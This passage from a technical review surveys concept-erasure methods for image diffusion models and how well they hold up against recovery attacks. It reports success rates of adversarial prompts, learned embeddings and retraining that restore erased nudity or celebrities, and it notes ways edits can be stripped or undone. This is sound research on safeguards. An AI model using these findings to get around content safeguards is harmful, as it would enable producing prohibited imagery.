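A is the size of the average difference that "cat" makes to the feature in the original model, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. R is the fraction of the difference that remains after the edit, limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose "cat" raises a feature by 2.0 on average in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 0.2 on average in the edited model. Then A is 4, R is 0.1 and V is 3.6. A feature that the edit hardly affected would have a V near zero.

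Shi and colleagues chose the ten features with the highest scores at each place and combined the original model's average differences for them into a direction d. While the edited model generated a picture, they changed its activity h at each of the three places to

h′ = h + α · d

where α sets the strength. They used the same direction at every position in the picture, at every denoising step and for every test prompt. As a control, they assigned the same values to randomly chosen features and added that direction at the same strength.

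They applied this test to 13 concepts and six erasure methods, including UCE, MACE and both versions of ESD. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough prompts for which the original model drew the concept and the edited one didn't. They counted a combination as recovered if a detector found the concept significantly more strongly, and in at least 20 percentage points more of the pictures, than with the random direction.

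Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing where in the network to intervene. Intervening where the concept's effect was most consistent recovered 22 cases, and intervening where it was largest relative to ordinary activity recovered 37. In total, 40 of the 67 cases were recovered by at least one rule, including 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content.

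With the better rule for each case, the direction for "cat" produced a detectable cat in 76% of pictures after UCE and 74% after ESD-x, compared with none for the random direction. After ESD-u, the rate was 10%. All five recovered style cases were for the painter Seurat, and in at least some of them the detector may have been responding to dots of paint in general.

The detector's standard was also lenient in other ways. Nine of the 40 cases it counted as recovered failed a further check on whether the rest of the scene had survived. After four of the edits, the direction for "bicycle" filled the picture with repeated frames, which displaced the person in the prompt. Some pictures that scored below the detector's cutoff had cat fur but no cat.

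Shi and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they had looked at some of the test results while developing the method. Counting a case as a success if either rule worked also inflates the total. They therefore ran a fresh test of "cat" after UCE, with new scenes and the direction and strength fixed in advance. Three people also rated a sample of cat pictures, and a pilot study repeated the method on FLUX.1-schnell after an edit had erased English springer spaniels.

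| Model | Cat detected in new scenes | Cat recognized by people | Cat and scene both right, according to people | Springer detected in FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 of 48 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 26 of 48 |
| Edited | 0 of 48 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6 of 48 |
| Edited, with random direction | 0 of 48 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 48 |
| Edited, with the concept's direction | 7 of 48 | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 48 |

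The new rate of 7 in 48 is about 15%, far below the earlier 76% and short of the 20-point margin that Shi and colleagues set for a recovery. But the detector's cutoff was strict, since it accepted fewer than half of the original model's own pictures. The human ratings are more persuasive, because raters found both a recognizable cat and the right scene in half of the pictures. The effect in that model is real, but probably smaller than it appeared in the first set of results. The FLUX pilot provides very little evidence, with only three more springers than the random direction produced.

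### What the added direction contributes

A direction taken from the original model contains information about the concept, and adding it can produce a cat that the prompt didn't ask for. Shi and colleagues added an early version of their cat direction to a model edited with ESD-x and gave the model 40 prompts for dogs. The detector found a cat in 29 of the pictures, compared with 2 without the direction and 3 with a random one. A dog still appeared in only 20. With 40 prompts for trucks, the direction added a cat to 5 pictures.

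So the test supplies the instruction to draw a cat, but it can't supply the whole picture, because the same 30 values apply everywhere and contain no layout. The network's own weights still determine where the ears go. Those weights may have kept the concept, or they may combine features also used for foxes and dogs. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information about the concept the edited models retained.

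For some methods, we can partly tell whether the concept was kept without a recovery test. UCE changes only the key and value matrices in the image network, so with the original keys and values the network would draw the same cat as before. In that sense the network certainly keeps the ability to draw a cat, and we only need to find out which inputs can still produce one.

ESD-u changes the other layers, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Shi and colleagues recovered only 5 of the 13 concepts it had erased. ESD-u may destroy more, or a direction measured in the original model may fit the altered layers less well.

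Other directions sometimes worked better than SAE-Audit's own, so a failure to recover a concept doesn't prove that it was erased. In the fresh scenes, features chosen by another method, SAeUron, produced a detectable cat in 21 of 48 pictures, as many as the original model. For styles, a direction that used all of the activity instead of a few features did better on average. The low recovery rate for Van Gogh may therefore reflect a poor choice of direction. That choice clearly matters, since a direction for the wrong concept worked only 4% of the time on average.

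### Comparing an edited model with one that never learned the concept

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to run the same recovery test on two models, one that has had the concept erased and one that developers trained without it. The useful measurement is the effort needed to reach a given success rate, such as the number of example pictures, the amount of retraining or the size of the push. If E stands for this effort, we can define

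saving = 1 − E_erased / E_untrained

Suppose the untrained model needs 200 pictures of bicycles before half of its images show a recognizable bicycle, and the edited model needs 10. The edited model needs 95% fewer pictures, a saving of 0.95, which would be strong evidence that it had kept something. If both models need 20 pictures, the saving is zero, and the recovery shows only that the models can learn bicycles during the test or build them from parts.

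Effort is a better measure than final quality because enough training can make the two models look alike, as it did for the artists' styles. But an edit such as ESD pushes the model away from bicycles, and retraining has to overcome that push, so the edited model might need more pictures than the untrained one even if it had kept the whole concept. A low or negative saving would therefore need checking with a test that gets around the push, such as giving the model a half-finished picture to complete.

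Unlearning researchers often call a model retrained without the unwanted data the "gold standard", but Bogen and colleagues point out that someone has to decide which data to leave out. That decision is also hard. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman would still leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, but removing everything related to comics, spiders, and the colors red and blue would exclude far too much.

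CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's drawings, but it could still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because it had learned from people's own photographs, including some apparently taken at Disney parks. A researcher who treated CommonCanvas as a model trained without images of Mickey would wrongly conclude that he is easy to recover from any model.

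Bogen and colleagues also note that training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can produce quite different pictures. A fair comparison would need several models of each kind.

Retraining Stable Diffusion without the concept would take a lot of compute, since training version 1.4 took about 150,000 GPU-hours. Ren and colleagues trained their photograph-only model in 11,432 GPU-hours, and a much smaller model would be enough to test the principle. Using simple images like those of Sethi and colleagues, researchers could train one model on every shape and then erase triangles, train another without triangles, and compare how many examples each needs to learn to draw triangles.

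Researchers could also use small models to test whether a recovered concept was rebuilt from parts the model had learned or supplied by the recovery test. They could train one model on red squares and blue triangles but no red triangles, and another on no triangles of any color. If only the model trained on the parts could produce a red triangle in the recovery test, rebuilding would explain its success. If both could, the test must have supplied the shape.

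The untrained model would also give developers a realistic target. If a model that has never seen a bicycle can learn to draw one from 20 photographs, an edited model probably can too, however thoroughly the edit removed bicycles.

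## What robust erasure costs

Developers of erasure methods reasonably reply that most of the methods that failed recovery tests were early ones, not trained to withstand a search for other inputs that recover the concept. AdvUnlearn showed that such training helps against searches over text, and later methods extend it to learned embeddings and to images generated without a prompt. These methods withstand more tests, but they also tend to damage the model's other abilities, and researchers disagree about whether that is avoidable.

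### Erasing the inputs that revive a concept

RECE, which Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, starts with a UCE edit and then calculates which embedding would undo it. Let W_old be a matrix before the edit, W_new the same matrix afterwards, and c the embedding of the erased word. RECE finds the embedding c′ that minimizes

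Σ ‖W_new c′ − W_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

where the sum covers the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. The first term makes c′ act on the edited model as c acted on the original. The second keeps c′ short, which limits the side effects when RECE erases c′ with another UCE edit. Both steps have exact solutions, so a full run takes 3.4 seconds.

In the toy example of UCE, the edit redirected "cat" to "cushion", but a third input, e₃, still gave the cat output (1, 0). With λ = 0.1, RECE's formula gives c′ = 0.91 e₃, so it finds the input that the first edit missed. Once a second edit redirects e₃ to "cushion" as well, no input to that matrix can produce (1, 0).

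NudeNet counted 646 exposed body parts in 4,703 pictures from the unedited model, 186 after UCE had erased nudity, and 66 after RECE had. Two search methods that used the edited weights still succeeded in bringing nudity back in about 65% of attempts against RECE, down from about 80% against UCE. A third method, Ring-A-Bell, needs no access to the weights, and its success rate fell from 33.1% against UCE to 13.4% against RECE. Gong and colleagues stopped after three rounds for nudity because later rounds found embeddings that no longer produced it, and erasing those would have damaged ordinary pictures without removing more nudity.

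*STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) searches more widely for embeddings that bring an erased concept back. In the first of two stages, it erases the concept, learns an embedding that revives it, erases that too, and repeats. This makes the model hard to attack but severely degrades its images, raising FID from 14.1 to 50.3. STEREO therefore discards the model and keeps only the embeddings.

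The second stage goes back to the original model and erases the concept once. Apart from a refinement that reweights the guidance, the training target is

target = ε(∅) + s · [ (ε(a) − ε(∅)) − (1/K) Σ (ε(pᵢ) − ε(∅)) ]

Every ε here is a noise prediction from the original model, the pᵢ are the K reviving inputs, s is the strength, and a is an anchor prompt that places the concept in a setting, such as "parachute in the sky". Subtracting "parachute" from that anchor leaves mostly sky, which the model learns to draw instead.

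STEREO needed only a few reviving embeddings. When it used none, a freshly learned embedding recovered nudity in 46.3% of attempts, according to NudeNet. The rate fell to 8.4% with one and 4.2% with two, compared with 66.3% for AdvUnlearn. After Van Gogh's style was erased, a classifier still found it in 17.0% of pictures made with a learned embedding. For tench, a fish, the figure was 9.8%. No other method in the comparison got below 51% for the style or 91% for the fish. STEREO was trained against the same kind of search, though with different example pictures, so it should do best on these tests.

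### Choosing a different target

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that a single word is the wrong target for erasure. When they used ESD to erase "nudity", the model's predictions also changed a lot for "naked" but much less for three looser synonyms. Adversarial prompts seem to lie near the middle of such a group of related words.

AEGIS therefore replaces the word in ESD's target with a learned embedding c′. It chooses c′ so that the original model's prediction for c′ is close to both the original model's prediction for the erased word and the edited model's current one, so c′ changes as the edited model trains. To protect other concepts, AEGIS also pulls the weights back toward their original values, but removes any part of that pull that opposes the erasure.

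Adding this target to ESD lowered the success rate of a text search for nudity from 76.1% to 26.1%. Adding it to the version of AdvUnlearn that edits the image network lowered the rate from 64.8% to 5.6%. Li and colleagues report that the full method cuts success rates by about 5% for nudity and 24% for Van Gogh's style under two prompt searches, with little effect on other concepts. Prompt searches are easier to withstand than learned embeddings, so these gains are weaker evidence about the image network than STEREO's.

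*VisualErase*, from October 2026, dispenses with words altogether. It starts with pairs of pictures. One shows the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it, such as a Van Gogh landscape and a realistic rendering of the same scene. Let z_t be the noisy latent of the first picture and z_ref the clean latent of the second. The noise prediction that would lead from one to the other is

target = (z_t − √ᾱ_t · z_ref) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

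Suppose √ᾱ_t is 0.8 and √(1 − ᾱ_t) is 0.6. One number in the Van Gogh latent is 1.0, the noise is 0.5, and the matching number in the realistic version is 0.4. Then z_t is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and the target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 1.3. In ordinary training the target would be the noise, 0.5, which leads back to the Van Gogh. The model learns the new target with both the picture's caption and an empty prompt, so the edit also covers pictures generated without a text prompt. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions for the realistic versions close to the original model's.

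The paper compares the methods on Van Gogh's style, using a style classifier. In the inversion test, researchers recover the style from a picture without giving the model any text.

| Method | Style named in prompt | Search over text | Learned embedding | Inversion without text | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% | 14.0 |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% | 14.5 |
| RECE | 18% | 64% | 40% | 72% | 13.8 |
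| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

The inversion column includes STEREO, which the earlier inversion studies had not covered. STEREO's 46% suggests that even a thorough search over embeddings leaves much of the style recoverable. VisualErase also scored 0% on four other prompt-based tests. Its highest rate on any of the seven tests was 8% when it erased a celebrity, Taylor Swift, and 0.1% when it erased nudity. One artist and one celebrity make a small sample, and none of the seven tests retrains the weights.

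### Damage to other concepts

Robust erasure appears to do little damage when measured by FID, which rises by less than two points for STEREO and less than one for VisualErase. But researchers compute FID on images generated from ordinary captions, few of which ask for anything close to the erased concept.

Tests that ask for other concepts by name, however, suggest that more robust erasure does more damage to those concepts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a classifier recognized unrelated concepts in 75.0% of pictures after UCE and 71.7% after RECE, but in only 52.8% after STEREO and 52.2% after gradient ascent, the two methods that best resisted the paper's recovery tests. Chatthee and colleagues likewise found that STEREO and another robust method, DUO, resisted recovery well but significantly harmed the concepts they were supposed to preserve.

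Shared features make this likely, and the toy matrix shows why. Suppose "fox" has the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8). The original model and the UCE-edited model both map it to (0.8, 0.6), but RECE's second edit moves it to (0, 1.4), because e₃ carries whatever a fox has in common with a cat. Adding "fox" to the list of concepts to preserve can't fully repair this. Any matrix that sends both e₃ and "cushion" to (0, 1) also sends "fox" to (0, 1.4), so the formula can only find a compromise. A real network has many layers and far more dimensions, which give it more room to keep the two concepts apart.

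Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Text Prompts* that erasure methods that learn from pictures of a concept may also pick up its shape, pose or surroundings, and then suppress unrelated things that look like it.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, made the broadest comparison so far. They used 13 methods to erase dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used CLIP to label the pictures. For each target, they also tested unrelated concepts and related ones, which they chose by similarity of activity in the image network. The values in the last two columns below are relative to the unedited model.

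| Method | Erased object absent when named | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 88.6% | 99.3% |
| ESD | 80.7% | 80.6% | 97.0% |
| TRUST | 94.2% | 76.4% | 98.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 71.5% | 99.4% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 56.1% | 93.5% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

No method removed the named object from more than 90% of pictures while keeping more than 80% of related concepts. TRUST, which retrains only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest. The strong erasers damaged related concepts, but they also suppressed the object when prompts only hinted at it. Such prompts, for example a jockey at a racetrack, produced the object 58.7% of the time in the unedited model and 3.5% of the time after STEREO.

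However, the column for related concepts overstates the cost. The relatives of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and those of "horse" include "mare" and "foal". A model that still draws puppies hasn't erased dogs, so part of what Wang and colleagues count as damage is successful erasure. Saha and colleagues, by contrast, counted it as a failure when models with "vehicle" erased still drew bicycles. Losing donkeys along with horses is real damage, and so is much of STEREO's 29% loss on unrelated concepts, since these don't overlap in meaning with the erased concept. Most of the other methods in the table lost very little on unrelated concepts.

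### Losing the ability to compose a scene

After erasure, a model may still draw bananas and dogs but fail at "a green banana and a brown dog". *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods of erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for this problem. It used two sets of harmless prompts to check whether each object appeared with the color, shape, position and number given in the prompt.

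On the larger set, T2I-CompBench++, RECE lowered the average score by 5.1%, ESD by 10.5%, MACE by 16.6% and AdvUnlearn by 36.6%. EraseDiff lowered it by 83.7%, which effectively broke the model. Scores for placing objects to the left or right of each other fell most, by an average of 41%, but the original model was so bad at this that small changes look large in percentage terms. Some methods had different results on the smaller set, GenEval, where AdvUnlearn, for example, lowered the score by 10.2%.

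Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition, but they also call the damage "neither uniform nor inevitable". In their tests, a method called ACE avoided nudity in 99.5% of pictures from 200 prompts that tend to produce it, with no change in its average composition score. UCE reached 93.5% and composed slightly better than the original model. These figures come from ordinary prompts, though, so ACE may be another method that preserves composition only because other ways of reaching the concept remain. STEREO would be the most useful test of this, but it wasn't among the 17 methods studied.

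### A law or a record of the methods tried

Wang and colleagues argue that no future method can escape the trade-off, and they offer a proof. They describe a concept as a region of the image network's internal activity, consisting of the activity that all the prompts producing the concept cause at one cross-attention layer. The overlap κ is the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Let ε be the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the erased concept, and γ the average amount by which the edit shifts the activity for other concepts. Then

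γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L limits how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activity shifts. The argument takes two steps. If a prompt always produced a horse and may now do so with probability ε at most, its activity must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. And if a share κ of the horse region also serves donkeys, the donkeys' activity has to move as well. With κ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and L = 0.01, the average shift is at least 76. With κ = 0.2 it is at least 19.

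The inequality follows from its assumptions, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. It sets a minimum on how far the activity must move, but no limit on how good the pictures can be. L is only a maximum on how fast pictures change as the activity moves, so the activity for a donkey prompt could shift a long way and still produce a donkey. The proof also assumes that erasing horses must move every prompt whose activity falls in the horse region at that one layer. An edit that separated horses from donkeys elsewhere in the network could leave the donkeys unchanged.

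The proof needs an additional regularity assumption to get from regions to prompts. Even if other concepts share 80% of the horse region, it doesn't follow that 80% of prompts about other concepts fall inside it, because most of those prompts may be about unrelated things such as castles and cars. The more unrelated concepts a model knows, the harder the assumption is to accept.

The measurements give the theory some support. After STEREO, the activity for related concepts shifted by 76 when the target was "castle" (estimated overlap 0.27) and by 233 to 257 when it was one of four animals (0.77 to 0.89). Because this mostly compares one building with four animals, Wang and colleagues added five targets to fill the gap, including trees, cars and butterflies, and ran four methods on them. The share of related concepts preserved fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as the overlap rose from 0.37 to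 0.83. On this evidence, overlap appears to matter, but less than the choice of method.

Several recent methods reportedly do better than STEREO. *SuMa* maps a narrow concept onto a close neighbor, such as a garbage truck onto a semi-trailer truck, and reports similar robustness with better pictures. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) observes that several methods leave a model unable to draw a tow truck after erasing garbage trucks. It reports that its method, PARSE, is the most robust in its comparison and leaves other abilities almost untouched. In *BARRIER* (2026), attacks using learned embeddings for nudity succeeded 13.7% of the time, which is good for a method without adversarial training, but its FID of 16.6 was slightly worse than STEREO's.

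These results call for caution because developers reported them for their own methods, and STEREO's paper also reported that it largely preserved the model. The same caution applies to VisualErase. When it erases Van Gogh's style, the examples used to protect the model's other abilities are realistic scenes, not paintings by other artists, and FID doesn't measure whether the edited model can still paint like Monet. The trade-off has therefore been observed only in the methods tried so far, though it has a plausible mechanism. A single method that passed the inversion and half-finished-picture tests and could still produce donkeys, tow trucks and Monet-style paintings would show that the trade-off is avoidable.

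### After the weights are public

Robust erasure also has to survive further training by users who download the model. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that after ESD had erased some celebrities, training the model on pictures of other celebrities brought the erased ones back. The success rates given above for RECE, STEREO, AEGIS and VisualErase do not come from tests of this kind, and Liu and Zhang retrained only models edited with ESD and UCE. Some methods, such as meta-unlearning, aim to stop a model from relearning erased concepts, but the evidence on how long robust erasure lasts is limited.

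Because concepts overlap, retraining a model on one concept might undo the erasure of another. If erasing horses damages the model's ability to generate donkeys, a user may well retrain it on donkeys, and that could restore features it also needs for horses. Whether this would happen after VisualErase is an open question, but it would be easy to test.

Any edit to the weights can also reveal what the developer erased, and making the erasure more robust doesn't remove this risk. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with both the original and the edited weights can usually identify the erased concepts, and how many there are, within seconds and without generating a picture. A result counted as correct only if it named every erased concept and no others. For erased objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy was 100% in almost every setting, including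 sets of 20 objects, and never below 94%. Single objects erased with AdvUnlearn or STEREO were identified every time.

This method can reveal which concept was erased. It doesn't restore the concept, which anyone with the original weights can already generate. If a developer erased a few private individuals at their request, the published file would help a stranger work out who had asked. The method may miss an unusual name, because it can only identify concepts on its list of candidate words. It also needs the original weights, which gives developers another reason to edit a model before releasing any version of it.

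## Whether the findings hold for newer image architectures

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model with a CLIP text encoder, a U-Net image network and separate cross-attention layers. UCE, ESD-x and MACE all edit those cross-attention layers. FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3, Qwen-Image and Z-Image have no separate cross-attention layers because their image networks are transformers that process text and image together. Developers therefore have to adapt the older edits before using them on these models, and findings from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not carry over.

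### Attention in both directions

In cross-attention, image positions read from text embeddings that stay fixed. In joint attention, the network puts the text tokens and the image positions into one sequence, and each of them can read from all the others. If the subscripts I and T stand for image and text, the attention weights form a matrix with four blocks:

A = softmax( [ Q_I K_Iᵀ , Q_I K_Tᵀ ; Q_T K_Iᵀ , Q_T K_Tᵀ ] / √d )

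| | Reading from image positions | Reading from text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image positions | Keeps parts of the picture consistent | Brings the prompt into the picture |
| Text tokens | Brings the unfinished picture into the text | Mixes the words with one another |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 does three of these jobs separately, in its self-attention layers, cross-attention layers and text encoder. Only the block in which text tokens attend to the image is new. Suppose the token "cat" puts 60% of its attention on text and 40% on positions in the unfinished image. The "cat" vector passed to the next layer then depends partly on the image, so it differs from picture to picture.

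Formulas like UCE's, which redirect a fixed list of embeddings, are harder to apply to joint-attention models. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every cross-attention layer receives the same embedding for "cat" at every step. In a joint-attention model, only the layer where the text enters receives that embedding, and deeper layers receive vectors that weren't on the developer's list.

The newer models also differ in whether text and image share weights. Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image are two-stream models, which compute queries, keys and values with one set of matrices for text and another for the image. Z-Image is a single-stream model, which uses the same matrices for both. FLUX has 19 two-stream blocks followed by single-stream ones.

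### What happens to the words

*Prompt Reinjection* (2026) measured how text vectors change inside Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. At each layer, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell from a token's vector whether the word was a noun, an adjective, a number, a spatial term or something else. Accuracy fell steadily with depth, especially for spatial terms. The researchers attribute this to training that scores only the image and so doesn't directly reward the network for keeping the text vectors informative. Adding early text vectors back into later layers improved scores on GenEval, a test of how well images follow prompts, by 6.48% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5.64% in FLUX.

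The classifiers only had to recognize types of word, so their results don't show how long a model can distinguish "cat" from "dog". But they fit the earlier finding that an object's identity enters the image in Qwen-Image's first block. In the same study, Li and colleagues switched off a quarter of Qwen-Image's attention heads (the parallel units within each layer) during the late steps, choosing those with the most attention from the image to the prompt's words. GenEval accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. An edit that changes how those heads respond to "cat" in the late steps would probably come too late to keep a cat out of the image.

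### Moving the older methods to new models

*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran several erasure methods on three generators and used NudeNet to count the remaining nudity, so architectures can be compared within one study.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 406 | 460 | 351 |
| ESD | 83 | 375 | 194 |
| UCE | 56 | 162 | 131 |
| RECE | 39 | 154 | 109 |

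ESD removed 80% of the detections in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 18% in FLUX and 45% in Stable Diffusion 3. UCE and RECE declined less, from 86% and 90% in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to between 63% and 69% in the newer models.

Other teams got different results with ESD on FLUX. In *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025), Jiang, Fan and colleagues tested two versions, which lowered the share of pictures with detected nudity from 44% to 21% and 15%. Chatthee and colleagues used ESD to erase Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. They never detected the erased concepts afterward, but the model's other pictures changed drastically. The outcome evidently depends on how researchers adapt the method, including which layers they train, so a poor result on FLUX may partly reflect a poor adaptation.

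*EraseAnything++* (2026) calls what remains after such incomplete erasure "concept residue" and attributes it to the missing cross-attention layers. It also identifies the T5 text encoder as an obstacle. Text-encoder edits avoid the problem of the missing layers, because the encoder still runs before the image network, but T5 can limit their effect. Lee and colleagues' edited CLIP encoder only about halved nudity in FLUX, probably because the T5 encoder was unedited.

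### How erasure works in FLUX

Jiang and colleagues compared attention maps from FLUX before and after erasure. In the ordinary model, the image positions where a ball was forming attended strongly to the word "soccer". EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX, removed most of that attention. The researchers concluded that existing methods all end up working in FLUX by suppressing attention to the tokens that name the concept.

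The maps show that attention falls, but not that the fall removes the object. ESD, for instance, trains the model's predictions and has no loss term for attention, so the drop could be a side effect. If lower attention does remove the object, erasure in FLUX is mostly avoidance, and the network should still be able to draw a ball when prompted by something other than the word.

Some of the usual recovery tests are poorly suited to checking whether the findings hold for newer architectures. Ring-A-Bell represents a concept by the average difference between the embeddings of prompts with and without it. With CLIP, the words closest to that difference were all related to the concept. With T5, they were words like "matter", "taking" and "according", because T5's embeddings depend heavily on the whole sentence.

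The basic version of Ring-A-Bell recovered nudity in 11% to 36% of attempts, as measured by the NudeNet detector, on seven versions of FLUX edited to erase it. Ordinary prompts produced nudity in 10% to 44% of attempts on the same models. A prompt search that used the edited weights succeeded in 64% to 98%, but it took more than 20 minutes per prompt, partly because the output of FLUX's T5 text encoder can contain nearly 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's.

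The same search worked well for everyday objects. After erasure with EraseAnything, CLIP recognized objects such as cars in 25% of pictures from ordinary prompts and 93% of those from the search. Van Gogh's style was harder to recover: a style classifier ranked it first in only 8% of pictures. By retraining the model's weights, Jiang and colleagues restored nudity in 72% to 99% of attempts, though the retraining may itself have supplied some of what came back.

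A low attack success rate on a word-based test is therefore weak evidence that an edit to FLUX is robust, as it was for RECE in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Erasing concepts from a single-stream model

Jiang and Fan also led the work on *Z-Erase*, which adapts erasure to Z-Image, a single-stream model with 6 billion weights. The team first tried suppressing attention directly by setting the attention-matrix column for the token that named the concept to zero, so that no token could attend to it. This removed an apple or the Eiffel Tower when the prompt used the exact word, but a small misspelling brought the object back.

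The same weakness appeared in the tests on nudity. Zeroing the token lowered the success rate for ordinary prompts from 83% to 22%, but four recovery tests raised it again to between 73% and 93%. Ring-A-Bell, one of the four, reached 83%, so its poor results on FLUX don't extend to all newer architectures and may be due mostly to T5.

Ordinary retraining with ESD or EraseAnything failed in a different way. When the team trained the shared matrices, even in only one layer, the model produced noisy, unusable pictures. The matrix that computes a key for "cat" also computes keys for every image position, so changing it to erase "cat" disrupts the whole picture.

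The remedy in *Z-Erase* is to apply the change only to text tokens. If h is the vector for a token or image position, W is a shared matrix and ΔW is the trained change, then

image positions use W h

text tokens use (W + ΔW) h

Suppose a shared weight is 0.50 and the trained change is −0.20. Text tokens then use 0.30, while image positions still use 0.50.

Training combines an ESD-style target with a penalty on attention to the concept's tokens. It also shuffles the words in the prompts so the edit doesn't depend on a word's position. Another term penalizes changes to other concepts, and its weight increases automatically when those changes grow faster than a set tolerance.

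On 4,703 prompts, *Z-Erase* reduced NudeNet's detections from 649 to 161, while FID rose only from 26.3 to 26.5. UCE did slightly better on nudity, with 157 detections, but raised FID to 38.4. UCE and the other older methods worked only because the researchers restricted them to the text tokens too. On HunyuanImage-3.0, which the paper also classes as single-stream, *Z-Erase* cut detections from 628 to 145.

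The four recovery tests succeeded against *Z-Erase* in 25% to 43% of attempts, compared with 11% for ordinary prompts. The rates for EraseAnything, adapted in the same way, were almost identical. The evidence of erasure is weaker for everyday objects. For ten concepts, including cats and cars, the paper's CLIP-based measure of the erased concept fell only from 24.7 to 23.1. But 30 people who rated pictures from several methods gave *Z-Erase* the best scores overall.

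### What stays on the image side

After this edit, the model still uses the original weights to compute queries, keys and values for image positions. A half-formed cat in the latent can therefore probably still develop into a finished one, as it could in Stable Diffusion 1.4 after UCE.

Joint attention offers a possible defense that cross-attention lacks. Text tokens read from the picture, so an edited token could in principle respond to a cat that is starting to form and push the picture away from it. But *Z-Erase*'s training discourages this when there is no prompt, because one of its terms penalizes any change in the model's predictions for an empty prompt. Avoidance is therefore the most likely result. Half-finished pictures would test this directly, but the paper's recovery tests didn't use them. The small SAE-Audit pilot on FLUX, which added a concept's internal signal back to an edited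 model, was too weak to answer the question for that architecture.

The formula also weakens the case for this kind of edit in downloadable models. A developer can't merge ΔW into W, because the image positions need W unchanged. The text tokens used the same W before the edit, so any file that contains the edited model also contains their original weights. A user can therefore undo the edit by removing ΔW, without retraining the model or finding the original.

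*Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) adds trained weights to both the text and image sides of FLUX's two-stream blocks and leaves the later single-stream blocks frozen. This changes how image positions take part in attention, which a text-only edit can't do directly. But the strength of the change depends on the prompt, so it may have little effect when the model produces the concept by another route.

### Changing what the words deliver

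Uni-AdaVD doesn't change the weights at all. Zhou and colleagues noticed that swapping the attention keys between FLUX prompts for a cat and a dog made little difference to the animal, whereas swapping the values turned one into the other. Keys mostly determine where attention goes, and values determine what it delivers. Their method therefore removes the erased concept from the values of the text tokens:

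v′ = v − δ · (v̂ · v / v̂ · v̂) · v̂

Here v is a token's value vector, v̂ is the corresponding vector for the erased concept, and δ sets the strength of the erasure. If v̂ is (1, 0), v is (0.6, 0.8) and δ is 1, the new value is (0, 0.8), which has no component in the concept's direction. The method makes δ larger for tokens that resemble the concept, so unrelated words change little.

Zhou and colleagues find v̂ in FLUX by averaging over all the words in the concept's description. Their examples suggest that T5 spreads a concept across many tokens, since blanking the values of either the words or the end-of-text tokens didn't reliably remove it. Kaplan and colleagues had found that one or two T5 tokens could usually produce a concept on their own. Both findings can be true if one token is enough for the model to draw an object but several others also contain some information about it.

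Uni-AdaVD reduced nudity detections from 406 to 26 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 460 to 146 in FLUX and from 351 to 60 in Stable Diffusion 3. EraseAnything got lower counts in the two newer models, 126 and 40, but changed ordinary pictures more. When Zhou and colleagues erased Snoopy from FLUX, they also tested what happened if they altered other vectors:

| Vectors altered | Match with "Snoopy" (28.1 before erasure) | Change in pictures of dogs (FID) | Change in pictures of cats (FID) |
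|---|---|---|---|
| Text values | 20.1 | 9.3 | 16.4 |
| Text keys | 27.1 | 23.5 | 26.7 |
| Text keys and values | 20.0 | 78.2 | 88.4 |
| Image keys | 24.0 | 29.4 | 46.9 |
| Image values | 23.9 | 161.6 | 204.0 |

Altering the image values badly damaged pictures of dogs and cats while removing less of Snoopy. This helps explain why so many methods for these models work on the text side. The result doesn't rule out erasure on the image side, because the concept's direction came from text and may be the wrong one for image vectors.

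In a 30-step run on FLUX, intervening in only the first six steps was enough to suppress Snoopy, but starting after the sixth step didn't work reliably. So FLUX seems to settle the main object early, as Stable Diffusion does. A starting image that already contained Snoopy might therefore get past the method, though the main recovery tests used adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Those prompts recovered the blocked concept in 27% of attempts overall, compared with 8% against STEREO. Like other methods that run during generation, Zhou and colleagues' method is easy to leave out of a downloaded model.

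### Keeping an erased concept near its anchor

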